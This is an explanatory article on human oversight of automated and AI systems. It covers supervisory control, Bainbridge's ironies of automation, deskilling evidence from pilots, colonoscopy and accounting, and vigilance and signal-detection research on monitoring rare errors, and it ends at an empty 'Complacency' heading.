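# Human oversight of autonomous AI systems, and how supervising a machine differs from the work it replaces

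## What does it mean for a person to oversee an autonomous system?

Human oversight of an AI system means deliberately monitoring the system while it is in use and intervening to reduce harm. It becomes necessary when a machine takes over a task that people used to do. The organisation then keeps someone nearby to watch the machine, approve what it does or step in. The machine may be a warehouse robot, a driverless taxi, a program that scores job applicants, or an AI agent, which is a system that turns a goal into a plan and carries it out with software tools. The European Union's AI Act requires oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Organisations also arrange it because these systems make mistakes.

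Overseers are people whom an organisation assigns to monitor a system and intervene in it, whatever their job title. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors in this role for three months, on a statistics course at a German university. The course gave its 159 students an AI assistant, and every week the students discussed and solved exercises with it in a chat window. Explaining exercises is ordinarily a tutor's job. The tutors still held tutorials and graded homework, but they also had to read anonymised logs of the assistant's conversations, look for bad behaviour and write feedback on at least five conversations a week. Reading the logs is monitoring, and a tutor intervenes if their feedback changes how the assistant answers the next student.

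### Supervisory control

Engineers studied how people supervise automated systems decades before chat assistants existed. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called this supervisory control, by analogy with a manager who gives general directions to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) set out the idea in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, after a workshop of nine specialists. In the strict sense, a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer senses and acts on its surroundings without waiting for the person. Their simplest case is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to stop the automatic door from closing.

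The supervisor's work is a cycle of five steps. Planning means deciding what the computer should control automatically and when to shut it down. Instructing means programming that plan into the computer. Monitoring means watching the automatic operation, which is usually normal, and adjusting its settings by hand while it continues. Intervening means interrupting the automatic control to stop a task, start another, handle an emergency or make a repair. Learning means using the experience to improve the next plan. The steps feed back into each other at different speeds. Small adjustments happen during monitoring, an intervention leads to new instructions after a longer delay, and lessons change the plan only at long intervals.

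The machine can do any of these steps, and the division of work varies between installations. In the nuclear plants of the time, electronics triggered the emergency safeguards in extreme conditions, while human operators took the follow-up actions and handled milder failures entirely themselves. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that the person's remaining work tends to be intermittent and to require thinking more than hand-eye coordination. By this measure, the tutors did only a small part of the supervisor's job, because they monitored and wrote corrections but the lecturer decided whether any correction reached the assistant.

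The list has lasted, with some revisions. In *Automation*, a short undated statement, Sheridan made diagnosing problems a separate step, bringing the total to six. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) revised the list for software developers who hand their programming to AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on tasks from their own projects, then asked each to draw a diagram of how they supervised. The revised list has seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix by hand, and update assets, which means turning guidance the developer keeps repeating into something reusable. Sheridan did not treat waiting and reviewing as separate steps. They probably became separate because a coding agent works out for itself how to do the task, and the developer comes back to finished work. However, each task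 had to fit into about forty minutes, so the scheme may miss what supervision involves when an agent runs for a day.

### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on AI often describe the person overseeing a system as "in" or "on" the loop, a term borrowed from control engineering. According to *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of such language, Sheridan's diagrams showed a real circuit of sensor, controller and actuator that an engineer could extend through a person. A program that ranks loan applicants has no such circuit, so describing a person as "in" or "on" its loop explains little about what that person does.

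Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, keep the two terms but define them by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process produces no result without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process runs by default and they can prevent, change or override the result. Baum and Laux place the boundary between two adjacent levels of a well-known scale of automation from 2000. At the first level, the computer needs the human's approval to act, while at the next it acts unless the human vetoes it within a limited time, even if nobody is there to do so.

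One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a car whose driver is in the loop for lane changes, because the car asks them to confirm each one, and on the loop for routing around traffic, because the car picks its own route unless they object. In an emergency, the same car brakes faster than anyone could correct it, so the driver can influence the braking only beforehand, if the car lets them adjust its sensitivity. The tutors were also on the loop, but with a delay. They read a conversation after the student had received the answer, so their feedback could at most improve later answers.

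Scholars disagree about whether approval counts as oversight. Baum and Laux hold that oversight proper belongs on the loop, since a person who must click "approve" for the process to continue is part of that process. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, in a talk summarised in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), lists both approval and monitoring as kinds of human involvement that serve the aims of oversight. The two views are closer than they appear, because Baum and Laux accept that the same person may both run a process and oversee it. An approval reduces risk when the person examines the output first and would refuse a bad one. Routine approval, which critics call rubber-stamping, keeps a human in the loop without providing any oversight.

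### Watching, and waiting to be called

People on the loop also differ in what prompts them to look. Some watch continuously, as in Baum and Laux's example of a safety operator who follows a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard, through camera feeds and overall figures, and steps in when they judge it necessary. Others look only when the machine, which otherwise works alone, reaches a case it cannot resolve and alerts them.

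AI agents push organisations towards the second arrangement. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group whose agent sorts her mail, drafts replies, declines requests and schedules meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she checks each action, she is back to dealing with her correspondence one message at a time, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she may learn of a breach of confidence long after it happened. They propose that she write down in advance the rules and values the agent must respect, along with escalation conditions that specify when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she inspects the logs and revises the rules. In Sheridan's terms, she does less monitoring and more planning, instructing and learning.

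This saves attention, but a person who waits to be called sees only the cases that trigger a call. An agent that is unsure whether to forward a manuscript may stop and ask, but one that mistakes the manuscript for a public one will send it, and no uncertainty threshold will catch the error. The later inspection therefore matters as much as the escalation rules, and Baum and colleagues present their scheme as an addition to monitoring and intervention during the work. The scheme is a philosophical proposal, and how well busy people would write such rules is an open question.

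### A framework, and a brain scan

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, is the most complete recent attempt to combine these ideas. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity whose goal is "sufficiently mitigating risks in the use of an AI system for a specific task". One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law indicates that they should. "Deliberate" means that someone has assigned the role and trained the person for it, so a passer-by who happens to notice a fault is not an overseer. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present is not enough to show that it works.

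The main illustration is a hospital that uses an AI tool to look for acute bleeding on CT scans of the head. The example has a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer contains the job and everything involved in doing it: the scan, the tool that highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding, the radiologists or emergency doctors who use it, and the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer contains the people, software and rules meant to catch problems in the task layer. The layers are divided by role, so one person can work in both. A radiologist is working in the task layer when she uses the tool to read a scan, and she is overseeing when she notices that the tool has misread the scan and overrides it.

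Oversight itself then divides by what the overseer can see and change.

| Kind of oversight | Who does it for the CT tool | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting the scan | The tool's output for one patient, set against the images and the clinical history | Override or ignore the output, seek a second opinion, alert the surgeons |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports across many cases | Retrain the model, change the interface, restrict or suspend the tool |
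| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, notices of adverse events, negligence claims | Order retraining, limit deployment, withdraw certification |

Systemic oversight exists because some faults can't be seen in any single case. If the tool misses bleeds more often in one group of patients, each radiologist sees at most an occasional error, and only someone who compares hundreds of scans can find the pattern. Compliance oversight is less clearly defined. In Gaube and colleagues' general description, compliance officers monitor in real time, but in their CT example, the officers rely on periodic audits and incident notices, which is easier to picture.

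The framework is a design tool, and it was tried out by filling in a template for four fields: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and radiology. The hiring example exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the checking to the other. Finding such a risk before a system goes live is useful, but it does not show that organisations using the template prevent more harm.

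### Handover, error detection and synergy

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an overseer can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, in which the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. For example, CT images may never reach the tool's server, or the patient may have moved too much for the tool to analyze them. The radiologist then reads the scan herself, provided she has noticed the failure and knows enough about the case to continue.

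Errors are harder to detect because the tool keeps running and returns a wrong answer that looks like all its others. For example, it might mark a harmless calcification as blood or miss a small bleed. Whether the radiologist catches the error depends on how visible it is, how skilled she is, and whether she has a workable way to correct it.

Synergy requires the radiologist to overrule the tool when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, often enough that together they do better than either would alone. A hypothetical example shows why this is a stricter test. Suppose the tool misreads 50 scans in 1,000. The radiologist corrects 30 of those errors but also overrules 40 correct readings. Together they misread 60 scans, so patients would have been better off without her intervention, even though she caught most of the tool's mistakes. To improve on the tool, she must correct more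 readings than she spoils, and for synergy the pair must also do better than she would alone.

### Understanding and causal power

All of this requires an overseer who understands the situation well enough to recognise when to act and has the causal power to affect the outcome. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, whose account Langer and colleagues summarise, add that the person's intentions must suit the role, since a capable overseer who does not care will not help.

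The person gains understanding by monitoring the system, and this can fail in several ways. The relevant information may never reach her, or she may miss it on the screen, or notice it and misjudge what it means. Her power to intervene depends on authority, skill and time, and on whether any available action would address the problem. A driver may understand that the car is about to brake for a shadow and still be too slow to prevent it. The tutors could read everything the assistant wrote, but the model was updated only once because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before it affected students. Faas and colleagues found that the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered.

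An overseer can also be unable both to detect errors and to correct them. The hiring system in Gaube and colleagues' template transcribes applicants' recorded interviews and scores each applicant for suitability. Poor sound garbles the transcript, especially when the applicant's first language is not English, and can lower the score. In their version, a hiring manager has a tool that warns of bad audio, and she is free to ignore the score. If she had no such tool and received the scores only after the system had sent out the rejections, she could not tell a weak candidate from a poor recording, or stop a mistaken rejection. She would still be trained, at her desk, and named as the overseer in the company's paperwork. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of control, because the person is responsible for preventing harm, and may be blamed for it later, but has no means to prevent it.

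## How does supervising a machine differ from doing its job?

Researchers in cognitive systems engineering mainly claim that new automation changes the kind of work people do, and that some of the resulting work is new (Hochstein, 2026, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*). Their field is a branch of safety science that grew up in the early 1980s around computer-controlled plants and vehicles. A pilot who watches an autopilot has the same seat, licence and responsibility for passengers as before, but on this view the job is not just the old one with less effort. If the researchers are right, nobody can work out an overseer's job just by listing the old tasks and crossing off the ones the machine now performs.

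### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of how supervising a machine differs from doing its job. It deals mainly with process plants, where operators control things like temperature and flow, and includes some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean an arrangement that produces the opposite of what people expected.

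Her argument begins with designers, who may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and want to remove them from the system. But designers make errors too, and she thought these could be a major source of trouble in running plants. People who had collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them. Designers also automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, and the designer may have given little thought to helping with them.

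Part of the work left to operators is taking over when the automatic control fails. Bainbridge compared how experienced and novice operators move a process from one level to another, for example to a higher temperature. An experienced operator makes a few well-timed adjustments and the process settles smoothly, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Because physical skill fades without use, an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice. Such an operator must wait to see the effect of each action, and can't easily tell whether an odd reading means the plant is faulty or the adjustment was misjudged. Something has probably already gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, so they need more skill than usual and fewer distractions.

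Taking over also requires knowing how the plant behaves and what it is doing now. Operators learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, and they recall best what they use often, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Someone in continuous control also keeps in mind predictions and half-made decisions about the plant's current state, which take time to build up. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't get this time, nor does a person whom an AI agent calls in only for the hard cases.

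The rest of the work left to people is monitoring, which is harder than it sounds. People cannot watch effectively for long when almost nothing happens, so plants rely on alarms, and then someone has to notice when an alarm has failed. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. A controller that opens a valve slightly further every hour to make up for a leak will keep the tank level steady until the valve is fully open.

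Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in asking an operator to monitor a computer that the company installed because it can do the job better than the operator. She called this an impossible task. If the computer weighs more variables, faster and more precisely, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, and the company has already decided that the operator's judgment is not good enough.

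Bainbridge's conclusion is too strong for some kinds of oversight. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, and an overseer may have information the machine lacks. A radiologist, for example, may have read the patient's history, while the scanning tool has only the images. A person who is worse than the machine on average can still catch some of its errors. The argument applies best to fast control systems, in which the person has neither extra information nor time to check.

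### One job, before and after

Airline flying is a useful comparison because pilots can fly the same route by supervising the automation or by doing the work themselves. In the cockpit described in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), a flight director works out which control movements the aircraft needs, and the autopilot and autothrottle make them. A flight management computer tracks the aircraft's position and guides it from one waypoint to the next, while an alerting system detects instrument failures. Without the computer, the crew can navigate by radio beacons, which they must tune and follow themselves.

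| | Flying by hand, with radio beacons | Supervising the automation |
|---|---|---|
| What the pilot perceives | Separate readings of height, speed, heading and beacon signal, which the pilot combines into a mental picture | A map of the aircraft on its planned route, the settings of the automatic systems, and warnings |
| Feedback from body and task | The pilot moves the controls and soon sees the instruments respond | The aircraft moves without the pilot's hands, and a wrong entry may show no effect until much later in the flight |
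| How often the pilot decides | Continually when steering, and at each waypoint when navigating | Mostly before departure, when entering the route, and later if the plan changes or a check looks wrong |
| How the pilot gains skill | By flying, since every journey is practice | In training, by following the computer's work closely, and on occasional stretches with the automation off |
| What counts as a good day | The pilot kept the aircraft where it should be | Nothing went wrong, or the pilot noticed in time |

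The change in feedback makes it harder for people to catch their own mistakes. In research Bainbridge cited, people controlling something by hand often saw the results within seconds and corrected their slips. People made similar slips when setting up automatic equipment, but without adequate feedback they didn't correct them as readily. The last row of the table is an inference from the others. A pilot who watches every instrument and one who daydreams will usually both have uneventful flights, so an uneventful flight is weak evidence that the pilot supervised well.

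The comparison supports the claim of cognitive systems engineering, because the supervising pilot has tasks that did not exist before. When the computer calculates a new point to begin the descent, the crew should check it with a rough calculation of their own, and when it changes course, they should consult the chart. Automation also removes work, which many people welcome, but it changes the job that remains. How much the job changes depends on how much of the task the person still performs. The job of a radiologist who reads every scan alongside an AI tool has changed much less than that of an operator who only watches a control panel.

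### What fades

Bainbridge based her predictions about skill on earlier studies and reasoning, and did not test them. Casner and colleagues tested similar predictions with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. All remembered thorough early training in flying by hand on basic instruments and in navigating by beacon, but only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and flight director off, and none practised beacon navigation.

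The pilots had mostly kept their hand-eye skills. During the arrival phase, with the autopilot and flight director off, they strayed from the assigned course once in 48 opportunities. They missed 7 of 48 speed targets and 5 of 48 altitude targets, compared with 4 and 1 when the autopilot was flying, but the differences were not statistically significant. They did worse on the missed approach, a busy manoeuvre in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away, missing 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

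The pilots did much worse when navigating without the computer. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune a beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But seven wrongly located the point at which to abandon the landing, three went below the minimum safe height for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot avoided every error of this kind. The researchers also switched off the automatic warnings and introduced instrument faults. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 still followed it away from their assigned height.

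Casner told the news service Inside Science that flying without automation means building and constantly updating a picture of the flight, and that the worrying problems were in this intellectual work. That picture resembles the running knowledge that Bainbridge's operators came in early to acquire. However, the results show manual control holding up better than Bainbridge predicted. A 1971 experiment had found the same pattern in pilots who stopped flying altogether for four months. They kept the hand-eye skills they had learned well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations declined.

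Nobody had tested Casner's pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, and the study had no comparison group that still navigated by beacon. The study therefore shows that the pilots did these tasks badly, but not how much their skills had declined. Given their early training, the most likely explanation is that they had lost some skill. The copilot in the simulator had also been told not to point out mistakes, so a real crew would probably have caught more of them.

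Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. They suggest that pilots keep their skills if they actively follow the computer's work and lose them otherwise. If so, a supervisor could stay competent by supervising well. But a correlation among 16 people can't establish this, and some pilots may be less attentive whether or not the computer is on.

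### How fast skill fades, and whether it returns

The most direct evidence on speed comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The doctor still performs the whole procedure, so the job changes less than it would if the doctor became a supervisor.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. The tool switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it once they were used to having it. They compared 795 unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the tool's arrival with 648 from the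 three months after, excluding the first 100 examinations with the tool in place at each centre, while the doctors got used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

We can't tell from the fall in detection rates alone whether the doctors lost skill or changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a change of habit, which a doctor might reverse quickly.

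The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but still list a possible change in patients as a source of potential error. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is lower than the unaided rate before the tool arrived. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both have been low. The researchers suggest that exposure to AI may instead lower unaided performance, which would make the tool look more useful in trials than it is. A group of centres without AI over the same months would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study had none. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at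 Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

A separate trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations across the three phases, with no significant change. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool, then to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for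 differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rate after losing the tool was no different from their rate before they had it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, appearing while doctors alternate between aided and unaided work and disappearing once the tool is gone. That is possible, but the two teams also measured different things. The Norwegian count left out the smallest polyps, so it would not show a decline in spotting them. The Norwegian study also ran for more than three years, long enough for ordinary experience to offset some loss of skill. Experience could also have offset some loss in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* described that result as reassuring.

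Reviewers have been cautious. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the Polish finding as a single-study signal that needs better testing, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) describes the colonoscopy evidence as inconsistent. A few months of AI assistance might lower unaided performance, but nobody has shown that the effect lasts.

An accounting firm in northern Europe suffered more obvious damage after relying almost entirely on software for seven years. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them staff at the firm. The firm's accountants had to track how clients' buildings, machines and vehicles lost value, under tax rules that often conflicted with accounting rules. In 2008 the firm bought software that did this automatically and filled in the reports.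 It worked so well that the accountants stopped examining the results and rarely opened the function that explained its calculations. Managers saw good results and did not insist on training.

In 2015 the firm replaced the software with a general system that lacked this function. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about figures that did not match. The accountants had not made an adjustment between the tax and accounting records because they had not realised that the old software made it for them. The firm brought in the software supplier's consultants to repair the accounts. The staff then studied the rules, worked through sample cases and took compulsory courses, and by mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

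This case shows that people can lose a skill without noticing and can recover at least some of it. But the researchers came across the problem during interviews on another subject and pieced its history together from people's memories. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills at any stage. A badly planned change of software may also have contributed to the trouble, since the managers did not know how much the old system did. A single firm can't show how common such losses are.

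### When lost skills may not matter

One reply is that people often lose skills to machines, usually for good reason. Few people who drive automatic cars suffer from being unable to change gear by hand. If a machine becomes reliable enough, perhaps nobody else needs to be able to do its job.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 opinion article, takes the opposite view. It argues that as AI gets better, people practise less and become worse at catching its errors, so the risk in oversight rises with the machine's capability. But weaker oversight does not always mean more harm, because the machine may improve faster than the overseer declines. If a machine makes 100 dangerous errors a year and a skilled overseer catches 80, 20 get through. If a better version makes 10 and its out-of-practice overseer catches only one, nine get through, so people are safer even though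 the oversight has become almost useless. If the new version instead made 40 errors and the overseer caught four, 36 would get through and people would be less safe than with the original machine.

Some AI systems are already designed for use where nobody nearby can check them. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients of a system that looks for damage to the retina, without a specialist reviewing its readings at the point of care. It detected 87.2% of people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Staff at such a clinic don't need to know how to read a retina, so the clinic can't count on them to catch the roughly one case in eight that the system misses. It has to decide whether that miss rate is acceptable.

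Bainbridge also saw cases in which human skill was irrelevant. If a process is easy and cheap to stop, the machine can stop it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, only an automatic response is fast enough. She thought that if no reliable automatic response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. An aircraft in flight is a harder case, because it can't just stop, and the crew may have time to do something useful if they know how.

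The accounting firm's software, however, never failed. The accountants' lost knowledge did little visible harm for seven years, and the trouble came when managers withdrew the system. An organisation can lose a reliable machine for many reasons, such as a supplier going out of business or a change in the law. The accountants had remained legally responsible for the reports throughout. Penttinen, in a commentary on the case titled *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, accepts that firms must let obsolete skills go to benefit from automation, but he objects when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand.

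So the reply holds when a machine is safe enough without human supervision and the organisation has another way to cope if the machine fails or becomes unavailable. An organisation that relies on this reply should also stop presenting its overseer as a safeguard against the machine's errors.

### Where future overseers will learn

Many of today's overseers learned the job by doing it. Bainbridge worried that the former manual operators who monitored the plants of her time relied on skills that later generations would not have. Two of the accountants in Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' study had joined around the time the software arrived. They could handle standard cases but never learned the finer points of the rules, and one recalled tuning out during training because the software already covered everything.

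Clinicians who rely on AI before they have mastered the basics may never master them. Doctors have started to call this "never-skilling", a term that appears in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (2026), a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation. *Ontological deskilling* (2026) reviews accounts of how it could happen, in which a machine takes over part of the work and trainees have fewer chances to repeat a task, be corrected and consolidate what they have learned. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (2026), which is more optimistic about AI in medicine, reports the same concern for doctors early in their careers.

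There is little direct evidence so far about people who train with AI from the first day. The less experienced doctors in Norway had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so it doesn't cover such people. The researchers had expected these doctors' improvement to persist after the AI was gone, but it did not clearly do so, which suggests that using a good tool is not enough to teach the skill.

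Employers may also stop hiring beginners when a machine can do their work. Hochstein, discussing a fall in junior recruitment at the AI company Anthropic, points out that an industry without junior engineers will eventually have no senior ones. Each company can hope to hire people others have trained, but this fails if no company trains them.

If ordinary work no longer provides practice, employers and training schools will have to arrange it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them simulators. Operators can learn the basic behaviour of a process on a crude simulator, but they need a realistic one to practise fast reactions. They can't rehearse a fault nobody has foreseen on any simulator, so she recommended practice in general problem-solving for such faults. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which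 rarely need intervention, may require the most spending on training.

The transplant society and the World Economic Forum both recommend regular practice with the AI off. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that this will be enough. After AI was introduced, its doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it, so if the decline was real, it happened despite that unaided work. Practice may help more when someone checks it and tells the learner what they missed.

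Having beginners do the work also costs money, because they do slowly, and sometimes badly, what the machine could do at once. They need teachers too. When the accounting firm began relearning its lost skill, it still had a director who knew the subject thoroughly, and it could call on consultants from the company that made the old software.

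## Can people keep watching a system that rarely fails?

Bainbridge's view that people cannot watch effectively for long when almost nothing happens goes back to research from the Second World War. British aircrew over the Bay of Biscay searched for German submarines by watching a radar screen for small blips. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council report, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he did so in the laboratory.

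### The clock test

Mackworth's clock test (1948) imitated the task of watching a radar screen. A pointer moved around a clock-like dial in single steps, and observers had to report when it occasionally jumped a double step. Over a two-hour session, their detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly.

Later researchers found a similar decline in many other tasks and named it the vigilance decrement. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15, so changing the person on watch every hour is too late to prevent it.

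Mackworth also found that a telephone call or a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline, as did telling observers how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research. An instruction in an overseer's manual to "remain alert at all times" is therefore unlikely to achieve much.

### Why attention fades

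Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, argued that performance declines because watching is hard work, rather than because it is boring. Ultrasound measurements showed that blood flow in the brain changed as performance declined. Physiological measures and people's own reports also showed that watching left them less engaged and more distressed, especially when the task was difficult. On this account, attention is limited, and a long watch uses it faster than the person can restore it. Grier and colleagues (2003) had tested this idea against the view that observers become mindless, and they also favored the effort explanation.

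The main rival explanation is mind-wandering, in which people still have attention to give but turn it to their own thoughts. According to a newer theory that combines the two accounts, people gradually lose control of their attention, so more of it drifts away. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, a 2022 test of this theory, found that this control declined along with vigilance.

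Exhaustion alone doesn't easily explain how quickly people recover. A telephone call helped Mackworth's observers, though it gave them little rest. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *Designing for human attention*, also describe an experiment in which tired participants became as accurate as they had been at the start once they learned that doing well would shorten the session. They could apparently still pay attention but had stopped finding it worthwhile until they were offered a reward. Mackworth's urging had not had the same effect on his observers.

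*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) reports two experiments using a task based on driving, in which people tracked a moving target while responding to some signals and ignoring others. Performance declined within about 12 minutes. The results gave some support to three explanations: that watching demands too much, that it demands too little, and that people come to see better uses for their attention. The 2025 review likewise concludes that no single explanation covers every case. Under any of these explanations, monitoring is a poor choice of light work for a tired employee.

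### Hits, misses and false alarms

The number of errors an overseer catches does not alone show how well they are watching, because someone who stopped every output would catch every error. Signal detection theory therefore distinguishes four outcomes. Stopping a wrong output is a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Stopping a good output is a false alarm, and letting it through is a correct rejection.

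The theory explains these outcomes by the overseer's sensitivity and response threshold. It assumes that each output seems more or less suspicious to the overseer. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, but some good ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspiciousness of good and wrong outputs, measured in standard deviations. The response threshold is how suspicious an output must seem before the overseer stops it. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms, while only greater sensitivity can produce more hits without more false alarms. Langer, Baum and Schlicker, in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using this theory to study how people oversee AI.

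The table compares a system that gets 1% of its outputs wrong with one that gets 0.1% wrong. In both cases, a hypothetical overseer checks 1,000 outputs a day, catches 80% of the wrong ones and needlessly stops 5% of the good ones.

| Per day | 1% wrong | 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 1 |
| Errors caught | 8 | 0.8 |
| Errors missed | 2 | 0.2 |
| Good outputs needlessly stopped | about 50 | about 50 |
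| Share of stops that are justified | 14%, or one in seven | 1.6%, or about one in 63 |

The overseer is equally skilled in both columns. Wrong outputs, which produce the hits, become ten times rarer, while the number of good outputs, which produce the false alarms, rises only from 990 to 999. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of stops that are justified is *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*). This share falls towards zero as *p* does, unless *F* falls too.

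The better system is still safer, since it lets through one error every five days instead of two a day. But each stop is much less likely to have caught a real error. The arithmetic is the same if a program raises the alarms and a person answers them. With the better system, someone who dismissed every alarm unread would be right more than 98% of the time but would never catch an error.

The overseer could respond by becoming stricter about what counts as suspicious, so that one stop in seven is justified again. The theory's standard formula, d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, gives this overseer a sensitivity of about 2.5. If that stays the same, a threshold strict enough to cut false alarms from 5% of good outputs to the required 0.2% or so also lowers the hit rate from 80% to about 36%. So when the machine improves, the overseer must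 either make many needless stops or miss nearly two-thirds of the remaining errors, unless they also become better at telling good outputs from bad.

### What changes during a watch

People seem to raise their threshold for reporting a signal during a long watch. One explanation is that they at first expect more signals than there are, and report fewer as they learn the true rate. The psychologist A. Craig found strong support for this in 1978 when he reanalysed 30 published studies. If so, part of the vigilance decrement is a sensible adjustment to rare events. This is one argument for adding known test errors to an overseer's work.

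Researchers have disputed since 1963 whether sensitivity also declines, as *The vigilance decrement* recounts. A 1977 survey concluded that it usually did not. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a decline in the great majority of them. Critics replied in 2016 that observers in many experiments make almost no false alarms, so their false alarms can't fall much further. When these observers raise their threshold for reporting a signal, only their hits visibly drop, so they appear to have lost sensitivity.

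A simpler possibility is that the person isn't looking. Observers who shut their eyes or daydream for a minute make no reports during that lapse, either correct or false. A 2021 experiment found signs of a stricter threshold, lower sensitivity and more lapses. But when other researchers applied the same method to a large existing dataset, they found evidence of lapses rather than lower sensitivity.

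The stricter threshold has the best support of the three. It is also probably the easiest to correct, because an employer can tell overseers that a miss is far worse than a false alarm. That instruction would not help an overseer who is looking at something else, like the safety operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### Complacency

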